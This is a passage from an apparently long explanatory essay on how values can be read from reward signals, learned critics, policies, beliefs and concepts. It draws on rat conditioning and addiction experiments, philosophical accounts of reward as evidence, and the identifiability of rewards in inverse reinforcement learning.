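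Balleine later found that changes in hunger can have a similar effect. Rats trained to work for a food when they were not hungry did not work harder for it when hungry until they had eaten it while hungry.

The rats' behaviour correctly shows what they are pursuing but is misleading about what they would enjoy. Marge made the opposite mistake when she avoided frog legs, which she loved once she tasted them. If values include things pursued by mistake, the rats valued the food until they tasted it, but they had already stopped valuing it if values depend on how they would respond to getting what they pursue.

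### Attraction to a signal for something disgusting

Research on incentive learning suggests that an animal has to experience an outcome in a new condition before its behaviour changes. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found an exception. They inserted a metal lever into a rat's cage along with a distinctive sound, then squirted a 9% sodium chloride solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth through a tube. The rats reacted with disgust. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of the levers.

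After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any salt or sugar.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, before they had tasted salt in their new condition, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They behaved the same as before towards the sugar lever and still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not made them more interested in levers in general. Learning to approach the sugar lever might have helped them treat a metal lever as attractive, but that can't explain why only the salt lever became more attractive. When the rats had free access to salt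 for several days, their attraction to the salt lever partly turned back into repulsion.

A stored estimate can't explain the first approach. The critic had learned from dozens of bad experiences with the lever and no good ones, so its estimate should have been strongly negative. The rats' brains must have combined the learned prediction that salt was coming with information about the body's present need:

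V(lever, body) = P(salt | lever) × R(salt, body)

P(salt | lever) is the learned probability that salt follows the lever, and R(salt, body) is the reward for salt in the body's current condition. If the probability is 1, and the reward is −4 normally and +3 when the body lacks salt, then a salt shortage changes the lever's value from −4 to +3 without further experience. Byrnes's example of the salty cracker works the same way.

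Robinson and Berridge say the result contradicts models in which a signal's appeal comes only from previously learned values. It does if the learned value is a single number attached to the lever, but it is compatible with a learner that predicts the outcome and evaluates it afresh. In this experiment, an observer would have learned more from the innate reward function and the belief about the lever than from the critic or the rats' entire history of behaviour, but would have needed to know what reward the function gives in a bodily condition that had never occurred.

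The post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* compares this result with an incentive-learning experiment that seems to contradict it. An important difference is that the salt lever was a signal and approaching it achieved nothing, whereas Balleine and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever to obtain something. According to Dickinson and Balleine's account, bodily needs can directly change how attractive a signal is, but an animal has to learn from experience what an outcome is worth as a goal.

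If this is right, an animal can have two evaluations of the same thing at once, one shown by how strongly a signal attracts it and the other by what it will work for. Lloyd and Dayan note that when experimenters set automatic responses to signals against learned choices, the animal often makes the automatic response, even when this is inefficient. Approaching something is then poor evidence that the animal has chosen it as a goal.

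### Wanting, liking and addiction

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "liking", the pleasure of getting something, from "wanting", the motivational pull of that thing or of cues for it, which they call incentive salience. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998), they reviewed the evidence, including a new study of animals with depleted dopamine. They concluded that dopamine is responsible for neither the pleasure of rewards nor learning about them, but may control how much an animal wants them. This conflicts with the view that dopamine carries the prediction error, although dopamine could in principle both train the brain and immediately affect motivation.

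Researchers measure liking in rats by the movements of their faces and paws. Sticking out the tongue and licking the paws indicate pleasure, while gaping indicates disgust. In the salt experiment, the rats wanted the salt before they had ever liked it, so the experiment separates present wanting from past liking. It does not clearly separate wanting from liking at the time of the test, because over 80% of the rats also showed signs of pleasure towards the end of the lever's presentations. When the rats later tasted the salt, these signs were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day. For addiction, the more important possibility is that the cues associated with a drug become more attractive while the drug gives the same pleasure or less.

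The commenter who raised the heroin example attributed an addict's new wanting to the actor. *Silencing the critics* (Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv, 2008) discusses a relevant experiment. Researchers gave rats repeated doses of cocaine. One to three months later, they recorded from neurons as the rats learned to respond to one smell to get sugar water and not to respond to another to avoid bitter quinine. The researchers then switched which smell signalled sugar water and which signalled quinine.

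They recorded in the ventral striatum, which many neuroscientists match to the critic, and in the dorsolateral striatum, which they match to the actor. In rats without cocaine, neurons in the ventral striatum distinguished the two smells before the rats were responding accurately. In the cocaine-treated rats, the recorded population in this area did not distinguish them at any stage, while dorsolateral neurons distinguished them slightly better than those of the other rats. The cocaine-treated rats learned the original task but adapted to the swap much less often.

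Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the critic may have been giving every situation the same value. In their version of the prediction error, which leaves out discounting, this gives

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s) = r

so the actor learns from immediate reward alone. Normally, a reward that the animal has come to expect produces almost no error. With a failed critic, every reward goes on strengthening the response as if it were a surprise.

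This could make a response hard to undo. Suppose that sugar gives a reward of 1, quinine gives −1, and all learning rates are 0.5. With a working critic, ten rewarded responses raise the actor's preference from 0 to about 1. When the response then brings quinine, the first error is −1 − 1 = −2, which returns the preference to about 0, and the next error makes it negative. With a failed critic, the same ten rewards raise the preference to 5, and each taste of quinine lowers it by only 0.5, so the rat needs ten bad outcomes to lose the preference, compared with one for a healthy rat.

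This partly supports the commenter's view, since a damaged critic could leave an actor with preferences that no longer match current outcomes. But the rats were choosing between smells that predicted sugar and quinine, so the experiment doesn't show where a desire for cocaine is located. Takahashi and colleagues also suggest that cocaine may instead disrupt the prediction error itself, while some other system trains the actor. They add that removing the basolateral amygdala restores cocaine-treated rats' ability to adjust when the outcomes are swapped. If abnormal activity there is the immediate cause of their difficulty, an actor whose preferences fail to update cannot be the whole explanation.

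Studies of rats that give themselves cocaine suggest that the location of the response in the striatum changes over time. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* describes a three-week experiment by Willuhn and colleagues. Signals for cocaine triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum after very little training, but in the dorsolateral striatum only after a lot. The later response did not develop if the researchers had damaged the ventral striatum on the same side of the brain. *A neuronal activation correlate in striatum and prefrontal cortex* reports a similar shift. After ten days, taking cocaine had increased a marker of neural activity in both the ventral and the dorsal striatum, compared with taking sugar. After 60 days, the difference was limited to the dorsal striatum.

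Early in drug use, wanting the drug seems to involve the critic's part of the striatum at least as much as the actor's. The actor's part becomes more important with long use, but the experiment by Willuhn and colleagues suggests that this change depends on the critic's part. Activity in a region doesn't prove that the region stores the desire.

A third possibility, from Robinson and Berridge's theory, is that the brain recomputes wanting whenever the person encounters a signal for the drug. Stress, hunger or a change in the brain's sensitivity could then cause a sudden craving without new learning, as salt deficiency did in the rats. If wanting were only a preference stored in the actor, it should depend much less on the person's current state.

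*Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* reports a result that is hard to explain with a simple version of any of these accounts. Rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin to intravenous cocaine, although cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum much more than sweet drinks do. They still did after repeated cocaine had strongly sensitized them to its stimulant effects. A large dopamine response to a drug therefore doesn't establish that an animal wants the drug more than other things it could have.

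### Where each reading goes wrong

No single part is misleading in every experiment. For each experiment, the table gives a wrong conclusion that an observer might draw from one kind of evidence, and a better source of information. Some entries depend on researchers' inferences about what a part contains, as with the critic of an avoiding rat.

| Case | Misleading reading | Wrong conclusion | Better source |
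|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs jumping after the shocks have ended | Policy | The buzzer still leads to a shock | What happens when a dog stays |
| Rats after 27 avoidances in a row | Fear of the signal (critic) | The signal matters less than it did | Policy |
| People who can cancel a shock | Danger ratings while the button works | They no longer expect the blue lamp to lead to a shock | Belief about what follows if they don't click |
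| People clicking after shock-free trials | Policy | They are still strongly afraid | Danger ratings, and clicking when it has a cost |
| Rats about to avoid a shock | Dopamine at the warning light | The light is pleasant in itself | What the rat expects after pressing |
| Rats with an aversion to a food | Policy, and the stored worth of the food | They would enjoy the food | Their reaction when they taste it |
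| Salt-deficient rats | Critic and past behaviour | The salt lever will repel them | Innate reward function, body state and belief about the lever |
| Cocaine-treated rats learning about smells | Ventral striatum (critic) | The two smells mean the same to them | Policy, and the dorsolateral striatum |

### From rats to considered values

These experiments show that avoidance, fear and reward can diverge, and the button experiments found some of the same divergences in people. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens with values a person can reflect on and endorse, such as honesty or loyalty to a friend, because none of them measured such a value.

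Even for ordinary fears, Carpenter and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on laboratory conditioning. Studies of specific phobias have found that only 18% to 57.5% of people can recall a direct bad experience that caused the phobia. Most experiments use arbitrary signals, such as shapes or lamps, but many real fears are of things that carry some risk. People can also deliberately reconsider what a situation means, which is hard to study in animals.

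People can therefore sometimes correct an evaluation without experiencing the situation it concerns, whereas Balleine and Dickinson's rats had to taste the food again. Susie, a socially anxious patient described by Moutoussis and colleagues, avoided coffee shops partly because she believed everyone there was very well dressed. She stood outside one for an hour, hidden from view, and recorded what people were wearing. Most were dressed casually, and she said that noticing this was enough to give her the courage to start going in.

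People can also act against an aversion because someone has asked them to. In Vervliet and Indekeu's second experiment, the red button stayed on the screen and still worked while participants faced the blue lamp, but written instructions asked them not to click it. Nobody did, although their danger ratings rose sharply. An observer who saw only their behaviour might have concluded that they didn't mind the shock, when in fact they expected one and had decided to cooperate.

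## Values held in beliefs and in the way options are divided

Susie's hour outside the coffee shop helped her by correcting a belief about coffee shops, without any reward or practice. Some writers think people also hold beliefs about their own values and correct them in much the same way. Others look for values in the concepts and categories a person thinks with.

### Reward as evidence about one's own values

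In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) distinguish learning from learning about something. A system learns if its behaviour changes to suit its surroundings, even if nothing inside it represents them. Learning about something requires a representation of it that changes with the evidence. Wentworth and Lorell think people learn about their values in this second sense. For example, someone may say that she thought she wanted a thing until she tried it, or that a goal she pursued for years was really a social script. She is saying that she was mistaken about her values, not only that an urge has gone away.

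Facts about the world don't seem to settle what anyone should want, so it is unclear what evidence such a belief could rest on. Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward is the evidence. In their example, a diner tries escamoles, which are edible ant larvae, enjoys the taste and concludes that they are good. Someone tells him what they are, he pictures squirming larvae, and the disgust lowers his opinion. Then he hears that escamoles are very healthy. He already believes that he values health, so his opinion rises without any reward signal. Finally, he reflects that an inborn aversion to putting insects in his mouth could have caused the disgust whatever his values were, so he partly reverses the downgrade.

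The last step is an inference called explaining away. Lorell illustrates it with a wet pavement, which rain or a sprinkler could have caused. Learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. To put invented numbers on the diner's case, suppose he gives a probability of 0.3 to escamoles being against his values and, independently, 0.2 to having an inborn aversion to eating insects. Either would certainly cause disgust, and nothing else would. Once he feels disgust, the probability that escamoles are against his values rises to

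0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.68

If he then becomes certain that he has the inborn aversion, the probability returns to 0.3, because he would have felt disgust anyway. If the aversion alone causes disgust only half the time, the disgust is still some evidence, so the probability ends at about 0.46.

The critic in the stove example can't make this correction, because it doesn't store what caused a reward. An observer who could read the diner's beliefs would therefore learn something that neither his reward signals nor such a critic contains. But the observer would be reading the diner's best guess about his values, and Wentworth and Lorell insist that such guesses can be wrong.

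### A hidden quantity that reward signals measure

In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives a more formal version. He starts by requiring that reward be simple enough for an innate mechanism to generate and that it be what the agent is trying to achieve. If innate signals for food, sex and injury meet both requirements, then science and love are only ways of getting more of those signals. If reward is instead the achievement of acquired goals, such as one's children flourishing, it is hard to explain how people acquire those goals, because learning them seems to require already having a goal.

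De Font-Reaulx proposes that different things meet the two demands. In his account, the agent tries to achieve a quantity he calls basic value, and reward signals are evidence of it. He compares this with sight, where signals from the retina update a person's representation of how far away an object is, but the representation is about the distance, not the retina.

In his model, a hidden parameter θ (theta) fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in situation s and arriving in s′. The agent never observes θ. It receives an observation o, whose probability depends on θ, and can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ. It can also learn without Bayes' rule, by putting o in the place of r in the usual prediction error:

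δ = o + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each situation, the estimates converge on the correct ones provided that the signal is unbiased, meaning that

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

Suppose an apple has a basic value of 1 and produces signals of 0 and 2 equally often. The errors cancel out, and the estimate settles around 1. But if a doughnut has a basic value of −1 and its sugar always produces a signal of +2, the estimate approaches 2, and eating more doughnuts doesn't correct it. De Font-Reaulx describes this kind of failure himself, with healthy eating as the basic value and sugar as the signal.

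A recording of prediction errors would not show whether an agent treats reward as its target or as evidence, because the update has the same form in both cases. The difference appears when the agent has other information. For example, a person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though they have received no new reward. The forum user paul dfr draws the same distinction and adds that an agent unsure of its reward signal has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, because later evidence might show that it was wrong about what is valuable.

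### Heroin and the electrode

On Wentworth and Lorell's account, someone who has never taken heroin can refuse it through the same process that raised the diner's opinion of escamoles. The person believes that they value their health and their friends, and that taking heroin would mean losing both. These beliefs explain the refusal, which the animal model of avoidance could not.

A first dose of a drug would produce a strong reward signal. In a sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare this rush to a television whose left half suddenly turns blue. The viewer concludes that the television is faulty, because televisions often fail this way, and not that half of the object on the screen has become a blue square. Drugs are likewise known to disturb reward, so the rush is poor evidence of what the person values.

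De Font-Reaulx treats wireheading as the equivalent of an optical illusion. Someone who knows that an electrode or heroin produced the signal can discount it. A rational agent trying to achieve basic value would also have no reason to use either to manufacture false evidence about that value.

Knowing about an illusion doesn't always remove it. Two lines can still look unequal after being measured, and many addicts know what causes the rush. Philosophers disagree about whether desires are more like beliefs or appearances. Alex Gregory argues that a desire is a belief about what one has reason to do, while his main opponents treat it as something close to a perception of value. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, sides with the opponents and argues that Gregory overestimates how sensitive desires are to evidence. If McCormack is right, an addict could believe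 that the drug is worthless and still find it attractive, and an observer would have to read both the belief and the attraction.

Byrnes raises a different objection. Some people who feel the rush say they love the drug and want more. In his view, what people say depends on how they react to the thought of themselves pursuing the drug. If they find the thought attractive, they plan to take the drug again and say they want it. If they find it unattractive, perhaps for social reasons, they describe the craving as an intrusion from outside. Calling the signal false would then result from their evaluation of the thought, so it could not explain that evaluation.

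A reply in the discussion suggests that the two accounts are compatible, because a person could estimate one value for the drug and another for pursuing it. The accounts still seem to differ about two pharmacologists who understand heroin equally well. If explaining away is right, both should discount the rush, but Byrnes would expect a pharmacologist who liked the idea of herself as a user to embrace it.

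### Someone who enjoys cruelty and refuses it

A commenter tested Wentworth and Lorell's proposal with a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts somebody but doesn't endorse hurting people and avoids doing it. He seems to like hurting people without wanting to. Lorell answered that the sadist can reason as the diner did. His pleasure might come from a hardwired response or from valuing other people's pain, and the more certain he is that it comes from a hardwired response, the less likely it is that he values their pain.

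Explaining away can't be the whole explanation of the sadist's refusal. In the calculation about escamoles, certainty about the inborn aversion only returned the probability to its starting point. Explaining away might therefore leave the sadist with no evidence that he values cruelty, but it gives him no reason to reject cruelty. That reason has to come from elsewhere, such as a belief that he values other people's happiness. The commenter thought the case involved two kinds of value and wanted a clearer account of the difference.

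The same reasoning casts doubt on values that people would not give up. A parent's pleasure in holding a baby probably has an innate cause too, but few parents who learned this would become less sure that they value the baby. Another commenter asked how anyone can know that their hardwired reactions are not values. After reading the replies, the commenter accepted the logic of explaining away but still didn't know when a reaction should count as interference.

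### Whether people discover their values or change them

Other commenters doubted that people learn about their values at all. One argued that someone who tries a thing and finds it disappointing has learned about the thing, not about their values. On this commenter's view, a teenager who later feels embarrassed by his highest ideal has matured, and his mature values did not exist before then. Another pointed out that people often say they used to care deeply about something and no longer do, which describes a change in their values rather than a mistake about them.

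Wentworth and Lorell accept that a person's values can change and that his beliefs about them can change, and they offer a way to tell the two apart. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* defines a change in values as a lasting change in the rewards themselves, which ageing or having children can cause. If the rewards would have been the same all along, the change is in the person's beliefs. Someone might think that he values power at almost any cost, then feel unexpectedly squeamish when he has to hurt others to get it. If he would have felt squeamish at any earlier time too, his values have stayed the same and he has found out what they are.

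The general test is compression, which means finding the shortest description that accounts for all the rewards. The values stayed the same if that description is a single consistent valuation, and changed if it is two valuations and a date of change. The salt-deficient rats' reward for salt went from negative to positive, but one short description covers both periods, that they valued keeping their bodies in balance. By the same test, Ines's values had not changed, because her rewards stayed the same even though her critic's estimate for a free Saturday fell when her habits changed.

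### What the estimate is an estimate of

Learning about something normally implies that there is a fact to learn. Byrnes doubted that people's desires converge on something called their values. Wentworth answered that the proposal concerns how the brain models the world, and that a brain could model values that don't exist. As an example, he imagined a reasoner that was built to believe it lives in the Game of Life, a simple grid-based simulation, but received its input from his webcam. It would keep trying to work out the positions of objects that weren't there.

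In the sequel, Wentworth and Lorell argue that human values are fictional in the way that Harry Potter is. No boy exists to check the books against, but readers can still discover things about him and predict later pages because the books depict him consistently. Reward signals correspond to the books, and a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent valuation would summarize those signals well. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the existence of such a valuation is an empirical claim that could be false for a given person.

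One commenter argued that this undermines the treatment of drugs and electrodes. If nothing lies behind the screen, the blue half is as much a part of the picture as the rest, and we have no principled reason to call it a fault. People who are horrified by the experience machine and people who would gladly enter it can each describe the same rewards in a way that supports their choice, and no further evidence could decide between them.

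Wentworth replied that this is normal for hidden variables. In the standard statistical model, even someone who knew the velocity of every particle in a gas would be slightly uncertain about its temperature. People with similar rewards might begin with different assumptions and so reach different conclusions about their values. But the uncertainty about values may be much larger than the uncertainty about temperature, because the rewards may leave it completely open whether someone values real friends or only the experience of having them. An observer would then need to know the person's starting assumptions, which the rewards do not contain.

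De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a scalar that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who optimizes for holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy, and de Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes Kurt's estimates accurate as a further question. But the convergence result depends on the answer. If there is no holiness, there is no true θ, and it makes no sense to ask whether Kurt's signals are biased. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx suggests that evolution has plausibly tuned how minds interpret such signals so that they steer people towards what is good for them. The signals could then be accurate or inaccurate about what is good for a person, but this can differ from what the person cares about, as with the self-sacrificing parent in the discussion of Butlin.

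Another commenter imagined a person who loses all reward signals and receives a device for programming new ones. Most people would presumably try to restore something like the old signals, guided by what they remember caring about. The commenter concluded that even a complete reading of the reward system would miss some of a person's values. Wentworth replied that the memory is like a temporary copy of a database. Engineers might use the copy to restore a lost database, but the database is still normally the authoritative record. That may be right about where the values came from, but an observer who arrived after the loss would find them only in the person's memory.

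### Values in the division of possibilities

Every estimate and policy so far has depended on a list of situations and actions, called a state space. In the stove example, "standing at the stove" was one situation and "touching" was one action. In open-ended decisions, a person has to supply the list. Someone planning tomorrow can ask whether to work or relax, or whether to stay at home or go out, and may act differently depending on which question they ask. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that a person's values lie partly in how they divide up the options.

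Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely kept the religious law, which forbids mixing meat and dairy. Masha is now an atheist and rejects the rule in what she says, feels and chooses. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself, "should I have meat or dairy?" She also still separates Shabbat, the day of rest, from other days and counts days from sunset. Aronowitz concludes that Masha values a secular life but still values parts of the religious one.

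A simpler explanation is that divisions merely reflect values that are located elsewhere. Aronowitz shows when this would be true by describing how someone might design an agent to walk through hedge mazes. The designer first fixes the rewards, for escaping quickly, and then chooses the best way of simplifying the maze. The worth of a simplification c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where VOR stands for value of representation, U(π_c) is the expected result of following the best plan made with c, and C(c) is the cost of computing with it. A maze walker needs only a floor plan, while an agent that trims the hedges must represent their height. Someone who saw only the two state spaces could guess which agent had which job. But the rewards came first, and together with the mazes and the costs they determine the state space, so it contains no values of its own.

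Masha's state space does not fit this pattern. Suppose she now cares only about how lunch tastes. Dividing the options into spicy and mild leads to lunches worth 5 on average, dividing them into meat and dairy leads to lunches worth 3, and the effort of making either division subtracts 1. The VOR is then 4 for spicy and mild and 2 for meat and dairy, so a designer who knew only her present values would have her ask about spice. Her actual question, about meat and dairy, makes sense only given her past.

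Aronowitz argues that human state spaces often have such independent sources. When people watch videos and press a key whenever a new event begins, French speakers are more likely than German speakers to mark an event when a moving figure changes direction. French tends to use a new verb at that point and German does not. Changing the divisions whenever values change would also take a lot of effort, because a person would have to translate old knowledge into each new set of categories. Aronowitz infers that divisions can outlast the values that shaped them, partly because stored memories are slow to update, but she knows of no study that has tested whether a person's past values persist this way.

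Masha's question could still be only a habit. The evidence from French and German supports this possibility, since nobody thinks that French speakers care more about changes of direction. It shows that divisions have sources other than present values, but it doesn't show that those sources are themselves values. A division also doesn't reveal which side a person favours. A kosher inspector and a cook who enjoys breaking the rule would both divide food into meat and dairy. Aronowitz herself notes that many different rewards could make the same state space the best one.

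Aronowitz's answer depends on two further cases. Hamza always chooses the option he thinks helps birds most. When he buys windows, he compares single with double panes, although he knows a visible coating matters much more to birds. If he regularly overlooks such distinctions, Aronowitz calls him ambivalent about birds, because caring about something involves attending to what affects it. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but his brother knows all about them, and Zaid has picked up his categories after planning with him for a long time. On the habit view, Zaid has made a mistake he should correct. Aronowitz thinks he has gained some reason to start caring about birds, though she is unsure whether others will find this intuitive.

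Hamza's case is more convincing than Zaid's, because Hamza's inattention changes what happens to birds in a way he would regret. Someone who hunts birds could use Zaid's categories just as well. Masha's case seems to fall in between, and it would help to know whether she would miss anything if the old question stopped occurring to her.

What a state space leaves out may matter more than what it includes. Most people know what heroin is but don't consider taking it when they plan a Saturday evening, so neither the actor nor the critic needs a stored refusal. An observer who found no low value estimate for heroin might wrongly conclude that the person was indifferent to it.

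### Values as concepts learned from a culture

Masha learned her categories from a community. Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, gives culture an even larger role. He proposes that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, such as fairness or honour, which the cortex acquires as it learns to predict what people say and do. He calls the proposal speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

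Millidge argues that innate rewards guide people strongly when they lack food or shelter but give little direction once they have both. People then ask what they should do, and they draw the answer from their culture's concepts. A person can imagine what a fair person would do and act on that without any reward. The cortex can also send signals to the brain's reward system, so that the concept of fairness comes to produce reward and trains new habits. Like Masha's categories, those habits can persist after the person has stopped believing in the ideas behind them.

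In this account, a concept is a point in a space where related concepts lie close together, and a learned function assigns a value to each point. If the function is linear, the value of a concept x is

V(x) = w · x

where w is a list of learned weights. In an invented example, "freedom" is at (1, 0) and the weights are (4, 0), so freedom has a value of 4. A certain tax policy is at (0, 1) and has a value of 0. If a person keeps hearing the two mentioned together, the policy might move to (0.6, 0.8), which raises its value to 2.4, although nobody has given a reason for it and it has brought no reward. Millidge thinks that propaganda works in this way, and that it explains why people's opinions on logically unrelated political issues tend to go together.

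To read a person's values, an observer would need to know both the person's concepts and how much weight the person gives each one. An anthropologist and a believer might understand a religion's idea of purity in equal detail, but only the believer cares about being pure, so an observer who saw only their world models could not tell them apart.

Byrnes disagrees with Millidge about how much of human motivation innate reward explains. He treats the desire to impress friends as an innate drive, like hunger, so in his view even a well-fed person has strong innate motives. He also suggests that much of what people wish they wanted comes from a drive for social status. For example, someone may find the thought of studying Swahili rewarding but not the studying itself, and so keep intending to study without ever doing it. Millidge accepts that status is rewarding but doubts that it directly explains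 nearly all behaviour.

Byrnes also sees no reason to single out words. He argues that people can value one meaning of an ambiguous word and not the other, and that some find it hard to put their values into words. Millidge answers that by "linguistic" he means abstract concepts in general, which he thinks language largely shapes. This removes much of the disagreement but makes his claim less distinctive, since Herd also holds that people attach value to abstract concepts.

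They also agree that a value can outlast the reward that produced it. Byrnes says that social drives and his own circumstances led him to think it good to act with integrity. He now feels some motivation to do so even when he is sure nobody would find out, though he adds that this motivation is not always enough.

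## Inferring reward from settled behaviour

An observer who watched Byrnes for years might see him act with integrity but would not know whether he did so for its own sake, for his friends' approval or out of habit. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward behind such behaviour.

IRL has its best chance of recovering a person's reward when the person has finished learning and their policy no longer changes. In this best case, the observer also knows the probability of every action in every situation and what each action leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the observer could learn both by counting, given a long enough record in which every action keeps recurring in every situation. More data of the same kind would not resolve any uncertainty about the reward that remained.

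### One policy, many rewards

Suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational at temperature 1, where the temperature sets how random the choices are. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, the person chooses a with probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Call the logarithm of that sum V(s). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

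ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Substituting this and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

V(s) plays nearly the same role here as the critic's estimate, but it includes a small bonus for the randomness of the person's choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists reach the same formula from different assumptions. Economists assume that people always take the best action, but that momentary influences hidden from the observer make their choices look random.

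The observer knows ln π(a|s) but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that for every function V, the equation gives exactly one reward function, and that an agent with that reward function would behave exactly as the person does. With n situations and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values V(s).

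Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream in the example by Marklund and colleagues, shows what this means in practice. Suppose she chooses vegetables on 90% of evenings, γ is 0.9, vegetables lead to good health and ice cream leads to poor health. The logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by 2.2, so

r(vegetables) − r(ice cream) = 2.2 − 0.9 × (V(good health) − V(poor health))

If health makes no difference to her, she must enjoy vegetables more than ice cream, by 2.2. If good health is worth 4 more to her than poor health, the difference in enjoyment is 2.2 − 3.6 = −1.4, so she prefers the taste of ice cream. She eats vegetables on 90% of evenings in both cases, so watching more dinners would not show which is true. Similarly, a person's refusal of heroin is compatible with any immediate reward, however large, if they expect something bad enough to follow.

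If the observer sets V to 0 everywhere, the inferred reward is ln π(a|s). This fits the behaviour perfectly, but it implies that the person wants every habitual action for its own sake. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly do something similar by treating people as if they cared only about immediate reward. They also show that the policy and V together determine the reward. So if this model of choice is right, an observer who could read both the actor and an accurate critic could determine the reward without ambiguity.

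In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied the same ambiguity by asking which extra rewards an engineer can give a learner without changing which behaviour is best. One answer is potential shaping. The engineer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every situation and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. The learner gains extra reward on entering a situation with a higher potential and loses it on leaving. Over a sequence of moves, these additions cancel except for the potential of the starting situation, which no action can change. Any two reward functions that explain Alice's policy differ by a term of this kind, with Φ equal to the difference between their V functions.

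This ambiguity does little harm while circumstances stay much the same. Rawat and Rust report that researchers applied IRL to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But reward functions that explain the same behaviour can lead to different predictions once actions have different consequences. Suppose a new pill guarantees Alice good health whatever she eats. She will still choose vegetables on 90% of evenings if she enjoys them, but on about 20% if she was eating them for her health.

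### When behaviour does identify the reward

The pill also suggests a remedy, which is to watch the same person in two settings. Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward, up to an added constant, if the reward is the same in both settings and either the discount rates or the consequences of actions differ enough. "Enough" has an exact meaning. Let w and w̃ be functions that assign a number to each situation, and let the tilde mark everything that belongs to the second setting. The settings differ enough if

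w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every situation and action only when w or w̃ is constant. Otherwise, someone could shape the reward with w in one setting and w̃ in the other without changing behaviour in either. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this to several people who share a reward function but face different circumstances. It also gives a milder condition that is enough for predicting behaviour in a new environment.

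The leftover constant doesn't affect any choice in these problems. A reward of −1 for a shock and 0 for safety produces the same choices as 0 for a shock and 1 for safety, so behaviour can't show whether a person's life is mostly pleasant or mostly painful.

An observer who has only one setting can instead restrict what the reward may depend on, for example by assuming that it depends on the situation and not on the action. The observer can then recover the reward if each action has only one possible outcome and a chain of links connects every situation to every other. Two situations are linked if different actions can lead to them from the same starting point. According to Rawat and Rust, an IRL method that tries to separate reward from V in this way worked well on a simulated four-legged ant. After the researchers disabled two of its legs, the ant used the inferred reward to develop a new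 crawling gait, while an ant trained by a method without this separation failed completely.

Economists often assume instead that they know the reward for one action in each situation. In a study of people who read serial fiction online, the researchers assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of 0, which let them work out the reward for reading on. Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are far from harmless. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly, so researchers can't detect the mistake from the data.

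### An animal that jumps at a harmless light

An observer who uses these methods normally assumes that the agent knows what its actions lead to. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and learned avoidance can violate it completely.

After the experimenter disconnected the shock, the preference for jumping of the learner in the light-and-shock example was still 1.5 higher than its preference for staying. If a Boltzmann rule turns these preferences into choices, the learner jumps at 82% of lights. Neither jumping nor staying now produces a prediction error, so the policy is settled.

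Suppose an observer knows that there is no shock and assumes that the animal knows it too. Staying leaves the animal safely on the left side of the box, and jumping takes it safely to the right side, so

r(jump) − r(stay) = 1.5 − γ(V(right) − V(left))

The observer can explain the jumping in two ways, both wrong. If the two sides are equally good, the animal must like jumping. If jumping is neutral, the animal must dislike the left side while the light is on. The observer could test these explanations by opening a door beside the barrier, since an animal that liked jumping would ignore the door. The learner's reward function actually gives 0 for jumping and 0 for either side. An animal with those rewards and accurate beliefs would stay as often as it jumped, and the true reward function is therefore not among the candidates. The observer also learns nothing about shocks, the one thing the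 animal finds bad, because no action leads to a shock in the observer's model.

Allowing for a false belief repairs much of this. Let q be the probability that the animal gives to a shock if it stays, and let the shock have a reward of −c. If nothing else has any reward, the Boltzmann rule gives

ln(π(jump) / π(stay)) = q × c

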